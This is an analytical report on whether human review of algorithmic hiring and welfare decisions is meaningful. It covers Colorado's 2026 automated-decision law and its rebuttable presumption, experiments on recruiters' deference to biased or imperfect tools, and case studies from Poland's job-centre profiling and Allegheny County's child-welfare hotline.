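Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, replacing a 2024 AI law that never took effect. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the law covers technology that produces scores, rankings or other output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person. Its main duties apply when the output "materially influences" an important decision, such as one about employment. Zweifel-Keegan explains that output meets this test if it was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. The law applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits.

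Colorado's enacted text excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information "for human review of administrative processing". A CV parser might qualify, if hiring counts as administrative processing. A tool that also ranks candidates would not, because ranking is not one of the listed uses.

The California and Colorado tests can lead to opposite results for the same use of a hiring tool. Suppose a trained manager reads the CVs, interviews the candidates, and uses a high match score to make a close choice between two of them. The manager's involvement takes the tool outside California's rules, but Colorado's rules probably cover it because the score affected the outcome.

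It is hard to prove that a score affected a decision, because an outsider can't see what the recruiter was thinking, and recruiters may not know how much the score swayed them. Colorado's attorney general, who had to write rules to implement the law, dealt with this by presuming that the score had an influence unless the employer produces evidence that it didn't.

The presumption has changed since the attorney general filed a first draft of the rules on 11 August 2026 (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). According to *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, a score triggered the presumption in that draft if it met three conditions: (1) it was about the person, (2) the decision-maker had reviewed it or the employer had used it to screen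 what the decision-maker saw, and (3) it was consistent with the final outcome. The draft offered two alternative standards for rebutting the presumption. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, thought employers would find the second easier to satisfy, and the attorney general's office chose that one for its next draft in October.

Colorado's attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. Matt Staney, who writes about recruitment, quotes them at length in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026). The state now presumes that a tool's output mattered to a decision if the output is a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, such as a match score, and the employer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process".

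An employer can rebut this with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output, and had the time reasonably necessary to do so, the authority to carry out their own review, and expertise in the subject. Evidence that the decision went against the tool's output also counts.

Including time is an improvement on the other tests. A recruiter with 400 applications to check in an afternoon may have the authority and training to disagree with the tool, but the employer would struggle to argue that the recruiter had enough time to review them independently.

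Overrides are less convincing evidence that a human really decided. If a manager rejects the tool's top candidate, the score probably didn't decide that case. But a rule that counts overrides as evidence could encourage employers to have recruiters depart from the ranking occasionally just to create a record. That would not help candidates and might leave some worse off.

If the employer can't rebut the presumption, the tool is covered, and rejected applicants are entitled to notices and can ask for human review. Staney points out that the presumption doesn't decide whether anyone discriminated.

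### The hiring manager in the rules

In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score during the decision. The manager can probably rebut it, "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". A manager who hires the person at the top of a ranked list without looking at anything else has no evidence to rebut the presumption.

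Suppose there are eight candidates and the manager hires the one with the highest score. Dated notes on each work sample and interview, with reasons for preferring this candidate, would be good evidence of an independent review. A calendar listing eight half-hour interviews would show that the manager had some time, but not how they used it. Fisher Phillips, quoted by Staney, warns employers that saying "a human made the final call" is not enough by itself.

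If 200 people had applied and the tool had chosen those eight, the manager's notes would not cover the other 192. For them the ranking may have been the entire decision, and describing the interviews would not show that a person decided to reject them. The August draft addressed this by including scores that screen what the decision-maker sees. Even without the presumption, an employer would struggle to argue that a ranking that ended someone's application was a trivial factor.

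A manager could also meet every condition in the example and still be influenced by the score. The University of Washington experiment on biased recommendations suggests that interviewing a candidate after seeing the tool's rating of 91 is different from interviewing them without seeing it. The evidence that Colorado accepts shows that a separate review took place, but not that the score had no influence, which is harder to prove.

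Employers can get better evidence by having the manager record a decision before opening the scores. The adopted wording refers to scores reviewed before or during the decision, which suggests that a score opened only afterwards would not trigger the presumption. However, most employers buy these tools to avoid reading every application first, so few are likely to work this way at the screening stage.

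### Objections from business and civil society

The US Chamber of Commerce criticized the presumption in October. Writing on its behalf, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the draft "conflates correlation with causation". At that point, the presumption still applied only if the score was consistent with the outcome. It would therefore apply even when a trained reviewer reached the same answer as the tool for entirely separate reasons. It would also apply more often to a more accurate tool, because good reviewers would agree with it more. Crenshaw also thought this would give employers less reason to pay for human review.

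The logic is sound but incomplete. If a tool is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 95% of the time, and a reviewer who accepts everything will agree with it 100% of the time. An outsider can learn almost nothing from a single agreement about which kind of reviewer it was. But this is also the best argument for a presumption. The employer can find out what its recruiter did far more easily than the applicant or the state can, so it makes sense for the employer to produce the evidence.

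The adopted rules seem to have addressed the Chamber's objection, but probably not in a way it liked. In the wording Staney quotes, the presumption no longer depends on whether the decision matches the tool's outcome, so it initially covers more decisions than before. A decision that goes against the tool now counts as evidence for the employer.

Crenshaw also asked the state to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as "if-then" cut-offs, because these tools exercise no discretion. The October draft already let employers rebut the presumption by pointing to hard cut-offs they applied consistently. A full exclusion would go too far, because it would cover knockout questions like the one Privacy International's candidate failed on Talenteria. People had written the criteria, but nobody had to look at the candidate before the tool applied them.

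Timing was the other main complaint. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology, banking and other business groups wanted the attorney general to reconsider the tight deadline. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules were published, a grace period or staged dates. The attorney general's office had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, but Crenshaw replied that this statement wasn't binding. The complaint about timing is reasonable, because the rules were adopted on 19 November and due to take effect on 1 January, which gave employers about six weeks to start recording reviews that many had never recorded.

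Civil society groups had the opposite worry. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the October proposals a positive step, but warned that companies could use some provisions to evade responsibility, according to EPIC. Its counsel Kara Williams told the public hearing that many of the draft rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility". The rebuttal may be one such provision. An employer could have its recruiters tick a form saying they reviewed the CV, had enough time and felt free to disagree. The presumption will achieve very little if the attorney general accepts that form as evidence.

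### The xAI lawsuit and enforcement

Colorado can't currently enforce any of this. On 9 April 2026 xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over the original 2024 law. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026) reported that xAI argued the law violated the First Amendment and other parts of the US Constitution. The US government joined the case on xAI's side.

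On 27 April a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the attorney general from taking action or opening an investigation over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, including SB 26-189. The judge has not found anything wrong with the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that Weiser had joined xAI and the US Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the deadlines.

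xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to make its request. Counting from 19 November, that would be 17 December, but Staney noted on 3 December that the rules were adopted and not yet final, so the period may start later. The court would have to rule by 18 December for the protection to end by 1 January. The law will almost certainly take effect while nobody can enforce it, and the attorney general will not be able to go back later and punish violations from that period.

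Enforcement will be lenient even after that. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and it gives rejected applicants no new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation, if correction is possible, before taking action. An employer can start keeping proper records in that time, but an independent review carried out then can't influence a rejection made months earlier.

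### What each test asks for

| Test | What makes the human's part real | What follows if it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, in the regulators' guidelines | Someone with authority and competence considers all the relevant data and can change the decision | A ban, unless an exception applies |
| SCHUFA judgment | The organisation that receives a score does not draw strongly on it | The score itself is an automated decision under Article 22 |
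| Amsterdam Court of Appeal on Uber | Staff do more than a symbolic check, and the company can show what they know and are qualified to do | The decision is solely automated, and the person is entitled to information about it |
| UK law | A person is meaningfully involved in taking the decision, considering how far it results from profiling | The decision is generally allowed with safeguards; stricter limits apply to sensitive data |
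| California | The reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision | Notice and access to information, and usually an opt-out or appeal, with an exception for some hiring tools |
| Colorado | The employer has evidence of an independent review by someone with enough time, authority and expertise | The law covers the tool, with notices and a right to request human review after a rejection |

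## How often recruiters catch a tool's errors in experiments

An employer could pass all these legal tests with a reviewer who misses most of the tool's mistakes. Measuring how many mistakes a reviewer catches takes an experiment, in which the researcher decides what the tool recommends and then compares the reviewer's choices with the right answers, or with the choices people make without the tool.

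### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

A reviewer's hit rate is the share of the tool's wrong recommendations that they override, and their false-alarm rate is the share of its correct recommendations that they override.

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewer overrides 60, and 30 of those 60 were wrong.

| | Tool was right (900) | Tool was wrong (100) |
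|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 870 | 70 |
| Reviewer overrides | 30 | 30 |

The reviewer caught 30 of the tool's 100 errors, a hit rate of 30%, and wrongly overrode 30 of its 900 correct results, a false-alarm rate of 3.3%. The number of overrides, 60, is not evidence of careful checking, because accuracy did not improve. The tool alone was right 900 times, and so was the reviewer (870 correct results left alone plus 30 errors fixed).

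Studies use different terms for how people respond to a tool's advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls overriding wrong advice "corrective" and overriding correct advice "detrimental". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

Overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are justified. If the tool is right 90% of the time, the hit rate must therefore be more than nine times the false-alarm rate. In the example it is exactly nine times, so the overrides don't improve accuracy. If the tool is right 95% of the time, the hit rate must be more than 19 times the false-alarm rate.

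Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who overrides everything has a hit rate of 100%. Psychologists combine the two in a measure called sensitivity, or d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and lower rates become negative. z(30%) is −0.52 and z(3.3%) is −1.83, so the difference between them, d′, is about 1.3. Someone who overrides at random overrides correct and wrong recommendations equally often and has a d′ of 0. Under the standard assumptions, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.3 who saw one correct and one wrong recommendation side by side would pick out the wrong one about 82% of the time.

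That sounds much better than a hit rate of 30%. The gap comes from the reviewer's threshold, or criterion, which is how much evidence of a mistake they need before overriding the tool. If the same reviewer overrode more readily, their hit rate could rise to 60%, but their false-alarm rate would rise to about 14.5%. They would fix 60 errors, make about 131 new ones, and lower accuracy from 90% to 83%.

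### Why rare errors slip through

A reviewer who simply wants to be right as often as possible should override less as the tool's errors become rarer. The standard measure of the threshold is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which is 1.18 in the example. The value that gives the highest accuracy is

c = ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ d′

where p is the share of recommendations that are wrong. With p at 10% and d′ at 1.3, the best threshold is about 1.7. At that threshold the reviewer catches only about 15 of the 100 errors and wrongly overrides about nine correct recommendations. If the tool is wrong just 2% of the time, the same reviewer should catch about 1% of its errors, which means accepting nearly everything.

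So recruiters who catch a small share of a tool's errors aren't necessarily lazy. But the calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. An employer that considers it worse to reject a qualified applicant than to interview a weak one should want recruiters to override the tool's rejections on weaker evidence, even if overall accuracy falls somewhat.

People do shift their thresholds in this way, according to research on visual search, where they look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts a simulated baggage task in which the share of targets that people missed rose four-fold when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before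 they would report one. Their thresholds rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Recruiters seldom get such feedback, so the laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for them. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and count more things as targets when real ones become scarce.

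People can learn in other ways that targets are rare, though. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. The students got no feedback during the main task, but the experimenters told them before each block what proportion of the cells was cancerous. When it was 10%, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. In much the same way, a provider that advertises its tool as 90% accurate tells recruiters that about 10% of its outputs are wrong.

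Adding more reviewers did not solve this, and the miss rate rose as Epping and colleagues added votes. If each person is independently right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. Individual students were right about the cancerous cells 48.9% of the time, so a majority of three would be right about 48.4% of the time. Voting helped in the less extreme conditions, where most individuals were already right.

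Boredom may be another cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays, and asked them after a quarter of the displays whether they had been thinking about something else. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and in half for others. In most of the analyses, mind wandering explained the extra misses when the T was rare better than the rarity itself did. Dewis and colleagues don't claim that it explains all of them, partly because that would contradict two decades of other research.

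Reading CVs differs from searching for a letter T, and a bad recommendation may have no visible feature that gives it away, so these studies don't show what share of a tool's errors recruiters catch. They do give a reason to expect that share to fall as the tool improves, because the remaining errors will be rarer and looking for them will be duller.

### Biased recommendations and equal candidates

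Hiring decisions rarely have a known right answer. One way to study a tool's influence despite this is to use equally qualified candidates and test whether the tool changes who gets chosen. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) did this in *No Thoughts Just AI*, the University of Washington experiment on biased recommendations.

The experiment had 528 participants in the US, recruited through an online research platform. Each participant did four shortlisting tasks. In each task, they had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men, and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). Names and membership of student societies signalled their race. Earlier raters had judged these four work histories to be of similar quality. The fifth CV was for a different job.

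Participants had to choose three people, so anyone who ignored the fifth CV had to take two from one group and one from the other. Wilson and colleagues counted how often the two from the same group were White.

In every task except the first, a simulated tool recommended some of the candidates. A neutral version recommended one candidate from each group. A moderately biased version favoured one group about as strongly as three real language models had in the researchers' tests, or favoured the other group to the same degree. A severely biased version recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

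For well-paid jobs such as construction manager, participants working alone chose White candidates for the two places 49% of the time. This rose to 90% with a tool that recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% with one that recommended only non-White candidates. When the tool moderately favored White or non-White candidates, the figures were 75% and 25% respectively, not significantly different from the tool's own rates.

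The 90% figure is the share of shortlists with a White majority, and those shortlists still had a non-White candidate in third place. The share of errors that participants caught can't be calculated from this experiment, because no single recommendation was wrong. Someone choosing among four equal candidates may reasonably use the tool to break the tie. The harm appears only across many shortlists, and each participant saw just three with recommendations. In the severe version, though, the pattern was easy to see on a single screen, because the tool recommended both White men and neither of the other candidates, or the reverse.

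The fifth CV comes closer to a test with a right answer, because the candidate was plainly unqualified. Participants shortlisted him in 345 of 2,300 tasks (15%), although the tool never recommended him. Wilson and colleagues treated these as failures of attention and excluded them, so the main results describe people when they were more attentive. The researchers also excluded tasks affected by an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526 for analysis.

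A low opinion of the tool did not reliably protect participants from its bias. Those who called its recommendations unimportant changed their choices by an average of only 4% when a severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49.3% when the bias went against those stereotypes. People may be watching for the kind of discrimination they have heard about. This analysis was exploratory, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding.

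Wilson and colleagues also tried an implicit association test, a short exercise that some employers use in diversity training. It measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into pairs of categories, here racial groups and high or low status. Some participants took it before choosing candidates and others afterwards. Those who took it first chose about 13% less stereotypically. For well-paid jobs, for example, they favoured Black candidates 13.0% more often and Hispanic candidates 12.7% more often.

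This is weak support for using the test as a safeguard. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The effect also depended on the status of the job, and the analysis did not show that people became better at resisting the tool. They may just have made less stereotypical choices with or without it. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their decisions, so any benefit may come from the reminder about stereotypes, which an employer could give more simply.

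### Professionals who knew the tool discriminated

In 2024, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers warned participants about the bias.

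The applicants were real people who had already done the "job", which in the hiring version was adding up sets of four numbers for five minutes. Each HR professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair, knowing each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The professionals earned money for every correct sum by one of the applicants they had chosen, so they had a reason to choose well.

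A third of the participants had no tool. Another third had a "fair" tool, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" tool, which used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told the last group that relying on the tool might lead them to discriminate. Both tools showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

Participants followed the two tools at the same fairly low rate. Even when a tool graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either tool. Instead, participants with a tool earned no more than those without one.

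Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice because it comes from software. The advice still changed whom participants chose. Without a tool, they tended to favour women. The fair tool removed that preference, while the generic tool led them to discriminate against women and Italian applicants. The fair tool did not reduce bias by nationality, because participants kept favouring the nationality they preferred.

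These professionals frequently overrode the tool but still passed on its bias. Their override rate alone would have made them look like independent reviewers, but they discounted good and bad advice to about the same degree. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said they wanted more guidance on when to override the tool and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

It isn't clear why Wilson's participants followed their tool so closely while these professionals mostly ignored theirs. One likely reason is that Wilson's candidates were equally good, so participants had little basis for disagreeing, while Gaudeul's applicants differed in obvious ways. The professionals had also stated their own preferences beforehand and seen a table of them. Recruiters may also distrust software more than other advisers. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters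 trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI.

In both experiments, the tool's bias affected people's final choices. People agreed closely with the tool in one experiment, while in the other its influence was weak but consistent. Neither experiment supports a general rule about whether people defer to machines.

### Recruiters with better and worse tools

The closest measure of how often recruiters catch a tool's errors comes from Dell'Acqua's working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which starts with a simple model of effort. A reviewer can accept the tool's answer without effort, or spend effort C to check the application and learn the right answer. If a correct decision is worth 1, checking is worthwhile only when the chance that the candidate is good, given the tool's answer, lies between C and 1 − C.

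In the model, a reviewer checks a candidate only when the chance of error is high enough to justify the effort. If that threshold is 10%, a reviewer whose tool leaves them 80% sure of a candidate will check. With a better tool that leaves them 95% sure, they accept its answer without checking and are wrong one time in 20. Reviewers with a useless tool are always right because they always check, and reviewers with a perfect tool are always right because it makes no errors. Accuracy is lower in between, so improving a tool can make the final decisions worse.

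To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software engineering job. The applications came from an international OECD survey that had also tested people's mathematical skills. The recruiters judged only mathematical ability, so every application had a right answer. They had either no tool or one that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and they knew which they had. They practised on 12 applications with feedback and then assessed 32 without it.

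The table gives the results for those 32, leaving out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures are estimates adjusted for differences between recruiters.

| Tool's accuracy | Advice followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| More than 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

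Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with no tool, while those with the 85% tool spent no extra time. The effect on attention is therefore clear, but the effect on accuracy is much less certain. The one-point difference between the 75% and 85% tools could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also took account of recruiters' confidence, the difference was borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06). Dell'Acqua's claim that employers may get better decisions from a worse tool rests mainly on that second measure.

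The same table shows that recruiters using the 85% accurate tool were right 74% of the time, which is worse than the tool would have done alone. They accepted some wrong answers without looking hard enough, but they lost much more accuracy by rejecting correct ones.

Out of every 100 applications, these recruiters overrode the tool on about 26 and finished with about 11 fewer right answers than the tool alone. By a rough calculation, about 18 of the overrides must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and about eight did the reverse. The tool made about 15 mistakes per 100 applications, so the recruiters corrected roughly 50% of its mistakes (the hit rate) and wrongly overrode roughly 20% of its 85 correct recommendations (the false-alarm rate).

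The same calculation for the 75% tool gives a hit rate above 90%, which is hard to believe when recruiters got 28% of applications wrong on their own. None of these hit rates is precise, because the inputs are rounded and adjusted, and small changes to them change the result a lot. The false-alarm rate for the nearly perfect tool is more reliable. Recruiters overrode about 15% of its advice, and almost all of those overrides were mistakes.

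Dell'Acqua's model can't explain that last result. In the model, distrusting the tool never does harm, because a reviewer who checks always finds the right answer. Real recruiters who look harder at a short application may just become more confident in a wrong answer.

### Face recognition, where the answer is known

Passport offices have long combined software with human reviewers to check whether two photographs show the same person, a task with a definite right answer. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested Australian Passport Office staff on a version of their work in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*.

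When someone applies for a passport, software searches existing photographs for similar faces, in case the applicant already has a passport under another name. It returns a short list of the closest matches, and a member of staff decides whether any of them is the applicant. In the experiment, each list had eight faces, and half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the matching face or decide that there wasn't one.

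The 24 review staff, who did this regularly as part of their jobs, gave the right answer for 48.1% of lists. Students and members of the public with no training were right for 47.6%. Anyone who answered "no match" every time would have scored 50% but caught no fraud. The review staff had worked at the office for an average of 8.2 years, and those with longer service did no better.

Seven specialist examiners, who spent much of their time comparing faces in suspected fraud cases, scored 69.1%. They were less likely than everyone else to pick the wrong face, but just as likely to say there was no match when there was one. White and colleagues could not tell whether training, feedback from colleagues or natural ability explained their advantage.

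The software had searched more than a million photographs for the eight that looked most like the applicant. This made the reviewers' job harder because the wrong faces were unusually easy to mistake for the applicant's. A screening tool creates a similar problem when it fills a shortlist with CVs that all match the advertisement, because any unsuitable candidates who get through are likely to look suitable on paper.

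Accuracy may have been worse in the real job than in the test, where half of the lists contained a match. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. The software is more than ten years old, and better software would return the right face more often, but a person would still have to recognise it.

### Simulated tools, lay participants and low stakes

There is little evidence that the poor results came from using amateurs. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference in Wilson's experiment, although probably few of the participants were professional recruiters. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists in how much rare targets shifted their decision thresholds. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, experienced recruiters seemed to benefit more than inexperienced ones from the 75%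 accurate tool but less from the nearly perfect one, because they were more willing to trust their own judgement. The best evidence that expertise can help comes from Australian passport examiners, but only seven were tested.

The simulated tools are a more serious limitation. Wilson's tool gave yes-or-no recommendations, whereas many real ones give a match score, which a recruiter can treat with more or less caution. The severely biased version was also more biased than the real models the researchers measured were on average, although those models preferred White candidates to Black ones 98% of the time for one set of well-paid jobs. The moderately biased version is probably still the better guide to what a recruiter might face, and participants followed its recommendations almost exactly. Dell'Acqua's two imperfect tools were real algorithms that software engineers had built for an earlier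 study, but they predicted only one measurable skill. Recruiters normally weigh several qualities that are harder to measure, so they have more room to disagree with a tool and less chance of discovering that they were wrong to disagree.

All of these experiments were short, so they are weak evidence of how a recruiter would perform on their 300th application of the day. Participants made a handful of decisions in Wilson's experiment and a few dozen in Dell'Acqua's, where accuracy did not decline over the final 32 applications. Research on mind wandering suggests that a recruiter would do worse after hundreds of applications.

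The stakes were low too. Wilson paid participants a flat $8.65, the HR professionals in Gaudeul's experiment earned about €6 on average, and Dell'Acqua offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy on top of an average hourly rate of about $40. Recruiters might take more care when their decisions affect a real applicant and perhaps their own reputation. But the pressures of a real job don't always favour the applicant. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. And a freelancer on an accuracy bonus has a more direct reason to catch errors than a salaried recruiter whose manager mainly wants the post filled.

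In one respect, the experiments made oversight easier than it often is in practice, because participants could see every candidate. Recruiters often never open CVs that a tool has ranked low.

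## What workplace and government records show about overrides

Outside an experiment, an employer or government office usually doesn't know which of the tool's recommendations are wrong. It can calculate the override rate, which is the share of all recommendations, right or wrong, that reviewers override. Sometimes it can also find out what later happened to the people concerned.

### Poland's job centres

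Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles according to how close they seemed to finding work. The profile determined what help a person could get. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of programmes, while those in profile I mostly got help finding vacancies. About a third of people were in profile III, and most of them got no help, because job centres hardly ever ran the programmes meant for them. Nobody could appeal against their profile.

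The program scored the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers, such as age and time out of work, from existing records. A counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview, choosing from preset answers that the unemployed person couldn't see. The program then suggested a profile, which the counsellor could accept or change.

Counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, about one in 170, according to ministry figures cited in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska). Roughly half of the counsellors had changed at least one profile, which means many of them knew how. But in nearly a third of job centres, nobody changed any profiles in the first six months (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021, *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*).

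Accepting the program's profile was much easier than changing it. Counsellors had to type a justification only if they changed a profile. The ministry could check the justification, and the software displayed a warning that it registered all changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

The counsellors also had very little time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor. The average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds for each question they had to ask. By 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less, so typing even a short justification would have added noticeably to the work. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) also blames poor training and unclear guidelines, according to *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*,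 a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

It is reasonable to ask counsellors to justify disagreeing with the tool, because a manager can't otherwise tell a careful correction from favouritism. But it was a mistake not to ask them to justify agreeing with it too.

### Whether the counsellors missed mistakes

The program seems unlikely to have been accurate enough to justify a very low override rate. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues concluded that it used unreliable data and misapplied a psychological measurement model, and that its designers had fitted its formula to assumptions they made in advance.

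One of those assumptions was how many people should be in each profile. The ministry wanted about 20% in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III, and adjusted the scoring to get close to that. It later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than a tenth of all unemployed people, although their chances of finding work had not changed. For many people, the profile therefore depended on how the ministry wanted to divide its budget.

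Nobody knows how many profiles were wrong, but the override rate limits how many errors the counsellors could have corrected. If 10% of profiles were wrong and counsellors changed 0.58% of all profiles, they corrected at most 5.8% of the errors.

The official figure understates the counsellors' influence, because they could also affect the result through the answers they entered. For example, the question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers, and homelessness wasn't one of them. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" if she thought the real problem was the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the automatic score.

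*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) also found that staff were critical of the program but often worked around it instead of openly correcting it. The ministry's statistics did not distinguish counsellors who chose answers to get a particular profile from those who agreed with the program. This workaround may have helped some people, but unlike an open override, it left no written reason that someone else could check.

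In a 2019 survey of one employee at each of 190 job centres, 58% said they usually or always changed a profile that seemed wrong to them, while 33% said they usually or always left it alone. The rest changed it about half the time. Yet corrections stayed below 4% of profiles, although they had probably become more common since the first months. Perhaps staff rarely thought a profile was wrong, or had already dealt with the problem through the answers. They may also have told the researchers what they thought a responsible employee should say.

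### How the Polish scheme ended

Pressure from outside the job centres ended the scheme. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to get the scoring rules and won in 2016. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. Single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to be in profile III. The Human Rights Commissioner then took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, rather than the government, should have decided what personal data the program could use. The government agreed to abolish profiling by December 2019.

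According to AlgorithmWatch, an official evaluation found that 44% of job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Someone who saw only the override rate would have thought staff were almost completely satisfied with the system.

### The Allegheny County hotline

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better when their tool went wrong. They answer calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. The tool uses county records to give each case a risk score. A technical fault caused it to calculate some scores from incorrect data, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low.

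*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the scores the tool should have given. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They missed some wrong scores, but they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. The study comes close to comparing hit and false-alarm rates in real work, which an employer can rarely do. However, it counted a score as wrong if it differed from what a working tool would have shown, and a working tool can also misjudge a family.

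The hotline staff had their own information about each case, because they had heard the caller and could look up the family's history in the county's records. If the tool had used the wrong data, its score might conflict with what they had just heard or read. Uber's reviewers in Kraków never heard the driver's side. Polish counsellors met the unemployed person, but spent the few minutes they had filling in the program's questionnaire, so they had little chance to form their own opinion before the profile appeared.

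The hotline staff were also used to making this decision themselves, and the county had added the score to help them. In Poland, the interview served mainly to produce the profile. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish scheme, argues that research on why people rely too much on automated systems has focused on their cognitive limits and neglected circumstances like these.

The type of error probably mattered as well. A fault that gives one family a strange score can be obvious to someone who knows the case. Poland's problems were in the formula and affected everybody, so a badly classified person didn't necessarily stand out. Allegheny and Poland differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered most. The comparison does suggest that requiring people to justify an override isn't enough to stop them from making one, because some of the overrides made in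 Allegheny also needed approval.

For hiring, this gives more reason to expect reviewers to catch parsing mistakes than badly chosen criteria, which affect all the candidates on the screen in the same way.

### Managers who hired against a test's advice

People don't always use extra information well. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green (best), yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. When a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available, the researchers counted it as an exception, a kind of override.

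Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. This suggests that they made exceptions for good reasons, such as an impressive interview, no more often than for bad ones, such as liking people with a similar background.

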